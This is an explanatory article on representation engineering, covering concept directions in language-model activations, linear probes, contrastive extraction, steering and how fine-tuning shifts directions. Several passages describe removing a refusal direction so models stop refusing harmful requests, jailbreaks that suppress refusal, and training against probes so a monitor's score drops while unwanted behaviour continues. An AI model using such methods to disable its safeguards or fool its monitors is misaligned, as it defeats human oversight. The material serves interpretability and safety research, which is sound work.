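# Representation engineering: reading, steering and detecting shifts in language models with concept directions

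## Background: activations, directions and fine-tuning

Representation engineering is a set of methods for studying and controlling a language model through its activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The methods rely on concept directions, which are vectors of length 1 in the space of activations that researchers take to represent concepts such as honesty or refusal. Researchers usually find a direction by comparing the model's activations on prompts that show the concept and prompts that do not. They can then add the direction to the activations to change the model's behavior, measure how strongly it appears while the model runs, or compare its strength before and after further training. The name dates from October 2023, but most of the techniques are older. Researchers still disagree about how much to trust the directions.

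### From text to activations

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of simple units called neurons that processes each token separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

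A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) writes out the steps for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Leaving aside a rescaling of each part's input, a layer that receives the vector h computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. This running sum is the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. That is why a direction in the stream is something researchers can both read and write. All layers add into the same space, so a vector that an experimenter adds at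 layer 10 becomes part of the input to every layer above it, a point that *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) makes in explaining interventions of this kind.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, has 28 layers and represents each token at each layer as a vector of 3,584 numbers, according to its settings file, Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces about ten million numbers in the Qwen model's residual stream, and there is little reason to expect any single number to be meaningful on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behavior. The rotation would change all the individual coordinates but preserve the angles between directions.

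The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 neurons per stream dimension. Models are usually thought to handle this through superposition, which means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

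### Measuring along a direction

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If the second vector has length 1, as (0.6, 0.8) does, the dot product is how far the first vector extends in the second vector's direction, which is called the projection of the first onto the second.

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Intuitions from two dimensions mislead here. In a space of 4,096 dimensions two random vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine that typically lies within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions is far more than random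 vectors would give. (Real activations crowd into part of the space, which raises the chance level somewhat.)

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives the common form, logistic regression, which converts that sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe for lying has weights (2, −1) and an offset of −1. For the activation (1.5, 1), the sum including the offset is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.73. The weights form a vector, so every linear probe defines a direction.

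Researchers most often judge a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if a lie-detection probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

A monitor also needs a threshold for raising a flag. At a threshold of 0.45, the monitor in this example flags one of the two honest answers (a false positive rate of 50%) and misses one of the two lies (a false negative rate of 50%). In deployment the false positive rate has to be very low, since even 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, and a monitor with a respectable AUC can still perform poorly at such low rates. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for harmful prompts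 on models that had changed since the probes were trained. The probes' AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Reading and adding directions makes most sense if models really do store concepts that way. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they do: models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), noticed that this familiar wording mixes up two ideas, that each concept is one-dimensional and that concepts behave linearly in the mathematician's sense. Olah thought the second mattered much more, and split it into two parts, which Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reproduces:

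- Composition as addition. When several concepts are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors. Feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style.
- Intensity as scaling. The strength of a concept, or perhaps the model's confidence that it is present, is the length of its vector. A passage that is probably about Monday, but ambiguously so, has a shorter Monday vector than one that names the day.

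In symbols, an activation is h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where each v is a concept direction and each x is its intensity. The dot product of h with v₁ gives x₁, plus x₂ times the overlap of v₂ with v₁, and so on for every other concept. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, these extra terms stay small and the dot product is close to x₁. If superposition has packed many overlapping concepts into the stream, the extra terms add up to interference. Steering is simpler in theory, because adding a multiple of v₁ to h raises x₁ by that multiple and leaves the other intensities unchanged. If activations do have this form, reading and steering both have a clear meaning and a known source of error. Otherwise they may still work, but nobody can predict when they will fail.

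*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis overwhelming, which seems too strong, partly because the evidence is of different kinds. A successful probe shows that a flat boundary separates two classes of activations, but this does not guarantee a consistent direction along which one could move an activation from one class to the other (*Do vision models know that three is three?*, 2026). Whether concepts can be added together is a separate question. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that much of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify its tools. They distinguish a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, from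 a weak one, that some are. There are already counterexamples to the strong version, while the weak one is so loose that hardly anything could refute it.

Whether a linear probe finds a concept can also depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than the more obvious black and white.

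### Where the field came from

The idea began with word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that they could do arithmetic with the vectors a network learned for words, so that king minus man plus woman lands near queen. This did not always work. Lee and colleagues note that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a broader one. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes to find out what information each layer of a network holds. Two years later Been Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish an image network's activations on, for example, striped patterns from its activations on random pictures, then used the classifier's direction to test how much stripes contributed to the network labelling an image "zebra".

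Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the approach and set out a programme for reading representations and controlling them. Their approach works from the top down, starting from a concept such as honesty and studying the pattern it makes across a whole layer, without first explaining the parts. They contrasted this with mechanistic interpretability, which works from the bottom up, trying to reverse engineer a network from its neurons and from circuits, the groups of connected units that carry out a particular computation. They borrowed the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by connections between neurons and another by patterns of activity across populations of them. The Center for AI Safety's lay summary, also called *Representation Engineering*, gives the simplest example, in which a model is asked to answer a question truthfully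 and then to answer it with a lie, and the activations are compared.

They argued that finding circuits takes a great deal of manual work. They also doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because networks with residual connections often keep working after researchers delete whole layers. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the redundancy that lets a network survive the loss of a layer can itself consist of circuits.

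The two camps have since moved closer. The residual stream, where representation engineers do most of their work, is a concept from the bottom-up camp. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe that most interpretability tools now use learned features, residual-stream directions or separate models that describe activations in words, and that few use neurons. They want researchers to reconsider neurons because, in the samples they examined, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

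### How fine-tuning changes a model

After a model's first long training run, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. This changes the model's weights, and since activations depend on the weights, any fine-tuning can shift the activations too.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts and desired responses, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those responses. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, a variant that needs less computing power and memory, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. A square weight matrix of width 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 16 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices) is defined by 131,072, less than 1% as many.

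Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that because this procedure doesn't refer to concept directions, there is no guarantee that a concept will keep the direction it had before training.

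The choice of fine-tuning method affects how much a model's behaviour changes in areas the training does not target. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on mathematics and programming, then retested them on refusal, truthfulness, flattery of the user and a dozen other traits. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, improving them about as often as it worsened them, while reinforcement learning changed them by an average of 1.5 points.

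Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, which shrinks a model of seven billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Unlike fine-tuning, it involves no training and changes the weights only by introducing rounding errors. Developers can combine it with LoRA by training the small addition on top of an already quantised model, a method called QLoRA.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can lead to broad harmful behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. In the standard example, developers fine-tune a model to write code with hidden security holes, and the model then gives hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. A developer who tests only the code would miss this behaviour, which is a large part of the appeal of looking inside the model.

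### The uses of a direction, and the disputes about them

Steering with a direction v replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, or removes the component of h along v. Monitoring computes the projection of h onto v at each token and raises a flag when the projection passes a threshold. Detecting a shift involves running the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and comparing their average projections onto v.

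All of this depends on v representing the concept in its label, and researchers disagree about whether it does. *Signatures of Steerability* warns that a direction computed from a limited set of contrastive prompts can also capture any other difference between the two sides. If the honest examples are also more polite, the "honesty" direction is partly a politeness direction. Hewitt's doubts are more fundamental, since he built a single vector that steers a model towards four unrelated tasks, with only the vector's length determining which one.

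Even if a direction's label is right for the original model, fine-tuning may make it wrong. Duan found that quantisation hardly affected frozen probes, while LoRA often made them stale. New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there but represented differently. Retraining the probes can therefore maintain a monitor, but detecting shifts is harder, because a lower average projection onto the honesty direction could mean that the model has become less honest or that it now represents honesty along a slightly different direction.

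The last dispute is about using the monitor's score as a training signal, so that the model is rewarded for activations that look harmless. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes the danger that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. One response is to keep refitting the probe as the model changes, but it is an open question whether that is enough.

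## How a direction is extracted from contrastive prompts

To extract a direction, a researcher records the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, uses a formula to reduce them to a single vector, and tests the vector on new prompts. The hard part is writing prompts that differ only in the concept. The computation is quick. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor for each behaviour.

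### Writing the prompts

Zou and colleagues use different prompts for concepts that a model can recognise and for things that it does. For a concept such as happiness, they show the model scenarios that vary in happiness and end each prompt with the unfinished sentence "The happiness of the scenario is", so that the next word depends on the model's judgement. When they left out this wording, the resulting direction was much worse at picking the happier of two scenarios. For something the model does, such as lying, they instruct it to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a dishonest person in the other, and follow both instructions with the same statement.

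The vgel.me guide *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* builds such prompts from about 300 simple facts. It cuts each fact off after one token, then after two, and so on, and places every fragment after each of the two instructions. Since the endings match, the activation at the last token can differ only because of the instruction. The instructions also need parallel wording. For a direction representing being high on psychedelic drugs, the guide uses "sober from psychedelic drugs" as the opposite, because "sober" alone would have mixed in alcohol.

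With this design, a direction meant to represent dishonesty might instead represent the presence of an instruction to lie. Zou and colleagues tried theirs on a few scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to do so, and it still responded to the lies. They did not measure this systematically.

Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question with two answer options, one of which shows the behaviour. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), a question might ask whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One prompt ends with the letter of the consenting answer and the other with the letter of the refusing one, so they differ by a single token. The datasets ranged from 290 pairs for corrigibility to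 1,000 each for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Because the experimenter supplies the letter, the model may not be in the relevant state. However, when Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue from a letter, it typically justified that answer. Another problem is that "A" and "B" are different tokens, and the activations always separated by letter. This difference averages out only if the answer that shows the behaviour is A about as often as it is B.

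*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) compares 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones to extract a direction for refusal. The requests need no added instructions or answers, because a chat model will already refuse the harmful ones and comply with the harmless ones. But the requests aren't matched in pairs, so the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. For example, a harmful request might ask for a virus that destroys data, and a harmless one for two benefits of going to college.

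The negative prompts can show the opposite of the concept or simply lack it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) formalizes this choice. Honest and dishonest prompts are both about honesty, so subtracting their averages cancels out the subject. If the negatives are random prompts instead, the difference also includes whatever marks honesty as the subject. But some concepts, such as volcanoes, have no clear opposite.

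### Choosing the token

A prompt yields an activation for every token, but most of these activations contain little information about the concept. Zou and colleagues usually take the last token, where the model is about to respond. For behaviors such as lying, they use every token of the response, reasoning that the model has to keep lying to produce each new word of a lie. Panickssery and colleagues use the token of the answer letter. Arditi and colleagues consider only the fixed tokens that a chat format places between the user's request and the model's reply. The last of these tokens gave the best direction for nine of their 13 models.

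The choice of token position affects what the direction responds to. Zou and colleagues took readings for the happiness task on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then added a remark in which the user suggested a random answer. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the word "happiness", a few tokens earlier. The representation at the last token apparently mixes the model's judgement with the answer it is about to give.

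Steering may need that mixture. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors from the answer itself with vectors from the boundary at which the model starts to carry out the task. Removing the boundary component from the answer vectors consistently weakened them. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) argues more generally that existing methods do not account for how unevenly a concept is active across tokens.

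### Computing the direction

Once the activations are in hand, the simplest estimator is the difference of means. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations on the positive and negative prompts at one layer, the direction is

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where the bars stand for length. This is the form that *Selective Steering* (2026) gives. Some researchers keep the undivided difference for steering, since its length shows how far apart the two groups are.

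For example, suppose activations have three coordinates, two positive prompts give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), and two negative prompts give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2). The means are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and their difference is (3, −1, 0). Its length is √10, or about 3.16, so the direction is (0.949, −0.316, 0). The positive activations project onto it at 2.53 and 4.43, and the negative ones at 0.63 and 0, so any threshold between 0.63 and 2.53 separates the two groups. The direction's third coordinate is zero because that coordinate averages 1 in both groups, even though it varies from prompt to prompt.

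Zou and colleagues mainly use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They subtract the activations within each pair, normalise the differences dᵢ, and take the first principal component, which is the unit vector v that maximises the variance of dᵢ · v. The method doesn't need labels, because it doesn't matter which member of a pair is the positive one. But −v maximises the variance equally well, so *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, flips v if the negative group has the higher average projection.

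PCA has a trap. It measures variation around the average, and if every difference is positive minus negative, their average is the very thing the researcher wants. In the example, the paired differences are (2, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 0). Subtracting their average of (3, −1, 0) leaves (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), so the first component is (0.707, −0.707, 0), about 27 degrees away from the difference of means. It describes how the pairs disagree with each other. The formula in Zou and colleagues' paper avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The inputs become (2, 0, 0) and (−4, 2, 0), which average (−1, 1, 0). Subtracting that leaves (3, −1, 0) and (−3, 1, 0), and PCA returns the difference of means exactly. (I.e. here, with two pairs and no normalising; with more pairs the match is close when the average difference is large compared with the variation around it.)

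The third common estimator uses the weights of a logistic-regression probe. The probe assigns each activation h a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) of being positive, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The direction is w divided by its length. Starting from zero weights, the first training step in the example moves w along (3, −1, 0), the difference of means again. Further training turns it. With only a very light penalty on the size of the weights, it ends up at (1, 0, 0), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

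The two estimators agree when activations within each group are equally spread out in every direction. Otherwise, the probe gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. If both groups are bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ (a table of how the coordinates vary together), the ideal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions in a Llama model and a Qwen model. For compassion, their average cosine was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest activations also overlapped more.

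The best method to use depends on the purpose. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove that adding the mean difference to negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, by average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This follows almost directly from the definition of a mean, and it doesn't guarantee anything about what the model will then write. Their experiments are better evidence. On all seven behaviours tested in a Llama 2 model, the mean difference steered multiple-choice answers more accurately than PCA or a classifier. However, they describe PCA without the sign reversal, so its weaker results may partly reflect the problem described above. *Where Steering Signals Come From* found PCA on paired differences to be the strongest method in its comparison.

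Zou and colleagues' test on happiness supports the same conclusion as Im and Li's. Logistic regression classified scenarios most accurately, but adding its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall across their tests. A probe such as logistic regression can rely on a small, clean difference that later layers don't use. I therefore expect the difference of means to be the safer default for steering, and a probe to work better when the only aim is to classify.

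### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually compute a direction at every layer and then choose among them. One way is to project held-out prompts onto each layer's direction and keep the layer that best separates the two classes, as measured by AUC. This method requires no steering and is suitable for monitoring. In the Llama 2 chat models that Panickssery and colleagues studied, activations began to group by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, the groups were mixed at layer 9 and distinct at layer 10.

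The alternative is to steer at each layer and find where the output changes most. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each layer's vector in turn and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 of the smaller model, a few layers after the groups had separated. When they added the layer-13 vector at other layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the information. A late layer can therefore be nearly useless for steering even when it is good for reading. However, they used the same multiplier at every layer, which could have favoured some layers because the best strength may vary with depth.

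A large effect is no use if the text falls apart, so the search also needs a limit on side effects. Arditi and colleagues searched over tokens and layers together, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests set aside for the purpose. They scored each candidate by the odds that the model's reply would start with a typical refusal word such as "I" (as in "I cannot"). The winner was the direction whose removal most reduced those odds on harmful requests, provided that it met three conditions:

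- Adding it made the model more likely than not to refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it barely changed the model's next-word probabilities on harmless requests. (The limit was a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, of 0.1.)
- It came from the first 80% of the layers. Near the output, a direction may stand for the word "I" itself, and removing it would only stop the model from saying that word.

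The chosen layers varied widely, from layer 21 of 80 in the largest Llama 2 model to layer 62 of 80 in the largest Qwen model, so knowing which layer works for one model helps little in choosing a layer for another.

### Testing it on held-out prompts

The best of many candidate directions tends to score higher on the prompts used to choose it than on new ones, so the final test needs prompts that were used neither to compute the directions nor to choose among them. Zou and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one set of prompts, the model scored 54.2% when they chose the layer on validation examples. It scored 64.2%, ten points higher, with the layer that did best on the test itself.

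Accuracy on held-out prompts shows only that the direction correlates with the concept. Zou and colleagues recommend three further checks: strengthening or weakening the direction to see whether behaviour changes to match, removing it to see whether performance drops, and restoring it to see whether performance recovers. In their happiness test, the vector from "Hate" to "Love" passed the first check but failed the second, since removing it caused no noticeable drop. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds a control, a random direction scaled to the same length as the real one, because adding any large enough vector will change what a model writes.

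### What can go wrong

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists ways positive and negative prompts often differ by accident: length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. In the worked example, suppose the third coordinate tracks prompt length, and both negatives happen to be short, so their third coordinate is 0. The difference of means becomes (3, −1, 1), and the direction becomes (0.905, −0.302, 0.302). A prompt now scores higher on the supposed concept just for being long. Adding more prompts of the same kind would only reinforce the error, and held-out prompts from the same source would not reveal it. Balancing length across the two sets would prevent the error, and testing on prompts whose length is unrelated to the concept would expose it.

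With too few prompts, the direction can also pick up quirks of the sample. In the example, the second coordinate enters the direction only because one of the two negatives has a 3 there, and two prompts are too few to show whether that is part of the concept. The problem is worse in high dimensions. Suppose a space has 4,096 dimensions, each coordinate varies independently from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference of means has length 8. With eight prompts on each side, the estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.24 with the true one. With 128 it is 0.71, and with 1,000 it is 0.94. Estimates are better than this in practice, because real activations vary mainly along fewer directions and matched pairs cancel much of the noise. Zou and colleagues find that 5 to 128 pairs usually suffice, but a small fraction of their runs with few examples did much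 worse because the first principal component had captured some superficial feature of the sample.

Balancing the prompts or adding more of them will not separate two concepts that nearly always occur together. Chat models refuse harmful requests, so Arditi and colleagues' contrast cannot by itself distinguish recognising harm from declining to help. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025 by extracting a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. They found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The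 refusal direction a researcher extracts therefore depends on which kinds of refusal the prompts cover.

### Directions without a contrast set

With several newer methods, researchers don't have to write contrasting prompts by hand. *AutoLexSteer* builds them automatically from a pair of words, such as "treasury" and "bank". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) needs only one word for each concept. For example, it records the activation at the end of "Tell me about volcanoes" and subtracts the activation averaged over 100 unrelated nouns in place of "volcanoes". This makes it practical to extract hundreds of directions (the study used 500 concepts), but each direction depends on a single positive prompt. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) uses probability weights instead of labels to find a direction for gender.

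The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts from the model's output vocabulary. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. As *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) explains, the method computes the Jacobian of the final layer's activations with respect to those at layer ℓ and averages it over many prompts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the vector for a token t as

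vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

where J is the averaged Jacobian, Jᵀ is its transpose and uₜ is the vector that the model uses to score t as the next token. To see why this works, add a small vector δ at layer ℓ. The final activation changes by about Jδ, so the score of t changes by uₜ · Jδ, which equals vₜ · δ. For a given length of δ, the score rises most when δ points along vₜ. The word "honest" thus gets a direction without a single prompt about honesty. What the direction stands for is a disposition to say that word, however, which is not the same as being honest, and a concept with no one-token name has no vector of its own.

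Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, also do without the concept word. They look for the directions at one layer that have the largest effect on a later layer, which takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. The researcher therefore starts with influential directions rather than with a concept, and has to find out afterwards what, if anything, the directions mean.

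## Steering: changing behaviour with a direction

Steering usually leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it takes little compute. *IDEEA* (2026) explains that it needs no training, and that the only preparation is to run the model once on each of a small set of contrasting prompts. A single number sets the strength of the effect, which ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Fine-tuning is slower to undo and has no equivalent setting for strength.

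Steering also tests whether a direction affects a model's output. For example, pushing the activations along an honesty direction might make the model tell the truth. A probe's accuracy alone cannot show such an effect, so Zou and colleagues place more trust in reading methods whose directions also steer. But a model might respond to an added vector even if it never uses that direction without intervention.

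### The operations

The worked example in the previous section gave the direction d = (0.949, −0.316, 0). A new activation h = (2, 1, 1) has a score, or projection onto d, of 1.58, which is between the average scores of the negative prompts (0.32) and the positive prompts (3.48).

Addition replaces h with

h′ = h + αd

Because d has length 1, the score rises by α. With α = 2, the activation becomes (3.90, 0.37, 1) and its score is 3.58, about the same as a typical positive prompt's. A negative α lowers the score.

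Removal, also known as ablation, subtracts the part of h that lies along d:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

In the example, this gives (0.5, 1.5, 1), which scores 0. Later layers can add the component back, so researchers often apply removal at many layers. A score of zero also doesn't necessarily mean the concept is absent. The negative prompts in the example average 0.32. In a real model, both groups can score far from zero, and removal then produces activations unlike any the model normally computes. A gentler variant uses h − (h · d − m)d to move the score to m, the average score of the negative prompts. With m = 0.32, the result is (0.8, 1.4, 1).

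Addition pushes every activation equally hard, whether or not it needs a push. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength depend on the current activation:

h′ = h + (c · h + b)d

Here c is a "sensing vector" and b is a constant, and each layer has its own c and b. The formula reduces to addition when c = 0, and to removal when c = −d and b = 0. Setting c = −d and b = 3.48 would give every activation a score of 3.48. We can also use c to measure something other than d. If the third coordinate were 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, c = (0, 0, 2) with b = 0 would add 2d on medical questions and do nothing elsewhere.

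Hsu and colleagues' method, CLAS, freezes the model and the direction, then trains c and b to make ten example completions per task more likely. In one demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B filled in a structured record. CLAS shifted the sentiment of two fields in opposite directions and left a third field of copied text intact, which a fixed α can't do.

### The early experiments

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Activation Addition* that steering could need only one pair of prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the layer 6 activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by 5 and added it to the activations at the start of the prompt "I hate you because". The model continued the prompt with a declaration of affection. Single examples like this are easy to cherry-pick, so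 their test with a vector for weddings is better evidence. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model more truthful by shifting the activations of some of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 1,024 of these heads. They trained a probe on each head using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, then shifted only the heads with the most accurate probes. They made each shift proportional to how much activations normally vary along that head's direction. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the truthfulness score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Larger shifts made the answers more truthful but less helpful, since a model can avoid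 saying anything false by declining to answer.

Li and colleagues took their directions and their test questions from the same benchmark. Zou and colleagues used a stricter design, extracting their honesty directions from unrelated instruction data before testing on TruthfulQA. They compared several ways of steering Llama 2 chat models:

| Method | 7B accuracy (%) | 13B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
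| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed honesty direction | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector computed for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Low-rank weight addition trained to imitate steering | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The fixed direction helped only modestly, while the contrast vector helped much more. The contrast vector method runs each question once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, then uses the difference between the two activations to steer the answer to that question. This takes more than three times the computation. Training a LoRA-style addition to reproduce the steered activations kept most of the gain with almost no extra computation when the model runs. Telling the model to be truthful, without steering, did not raise its accuracy.

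MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that counts a player's harmful acts, provided another test of the low-rank method. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model away from immorality and power-seeking lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while its game reward stayed at about 19.5. Steering towards them raised the immorality score to 110.0. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the same steering towards immorality changed the score by only one point.

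To steer with contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues added each vector at every token after the user's question. The vectors changed open-ended answers as well as multiple-choice ones. They had a further effect when combined with fine-tuning or system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and reduced the model's general ability only slightly.

Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction largely stopped each model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The first result shows that refusal depends on the direction, and the second that the direction is enough to trigger it. Activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, and developers train refusal on many kinds of request, yet the behaviour depends on something close to a single dimension.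 A model could still represent harmful requests along several directions, with many separate judgements feeding into the one that controls refusal. That would fit the finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions. The results suggest that safety training left these models with a fragile safeguard.

### Steering during training

Researchers can also steer a model while fine-tuning it, to control what it learns. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for unwanted traits, including malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They then fine-tuned models on data that would normally teach those traits, and added the direction for the trait throughout training to prevent the models from learning it.

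The worked example shows why adding the vector during training can help. Suppose the training data would push the score of h from 1.58 to 3.58. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model produces the extra 2 by itself. If the researcher adds 2d during training, the score is already 3.58, so the weights don't need to change to raise it. When the researcher removes the vector after training, the score falls back to 1.58. In practice, α will not exactly match the shift the data would cause, and the model can learn the trait from the data in ways that d does not capture. Still, in tests on a Qwen and a Llama model, this "preventative steering" limited the growth of the traits and did less damage to general ability than steering against them after fine-tuning.

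Concept ablation fine-tuning serves the same purpose through the opposite operation, removing unwanted directions from the activations during training (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*). Fine-tuning computes a gradient g, which measures how a small change in each activation would affect the training error, and passes it backwards through the network. Removing a unit-length direction d turns g into g − (g · d)d, which has no component along d. Training therefore gets no signal at that point in the network to use the direction more or less. After training, the model runs without the removal step.

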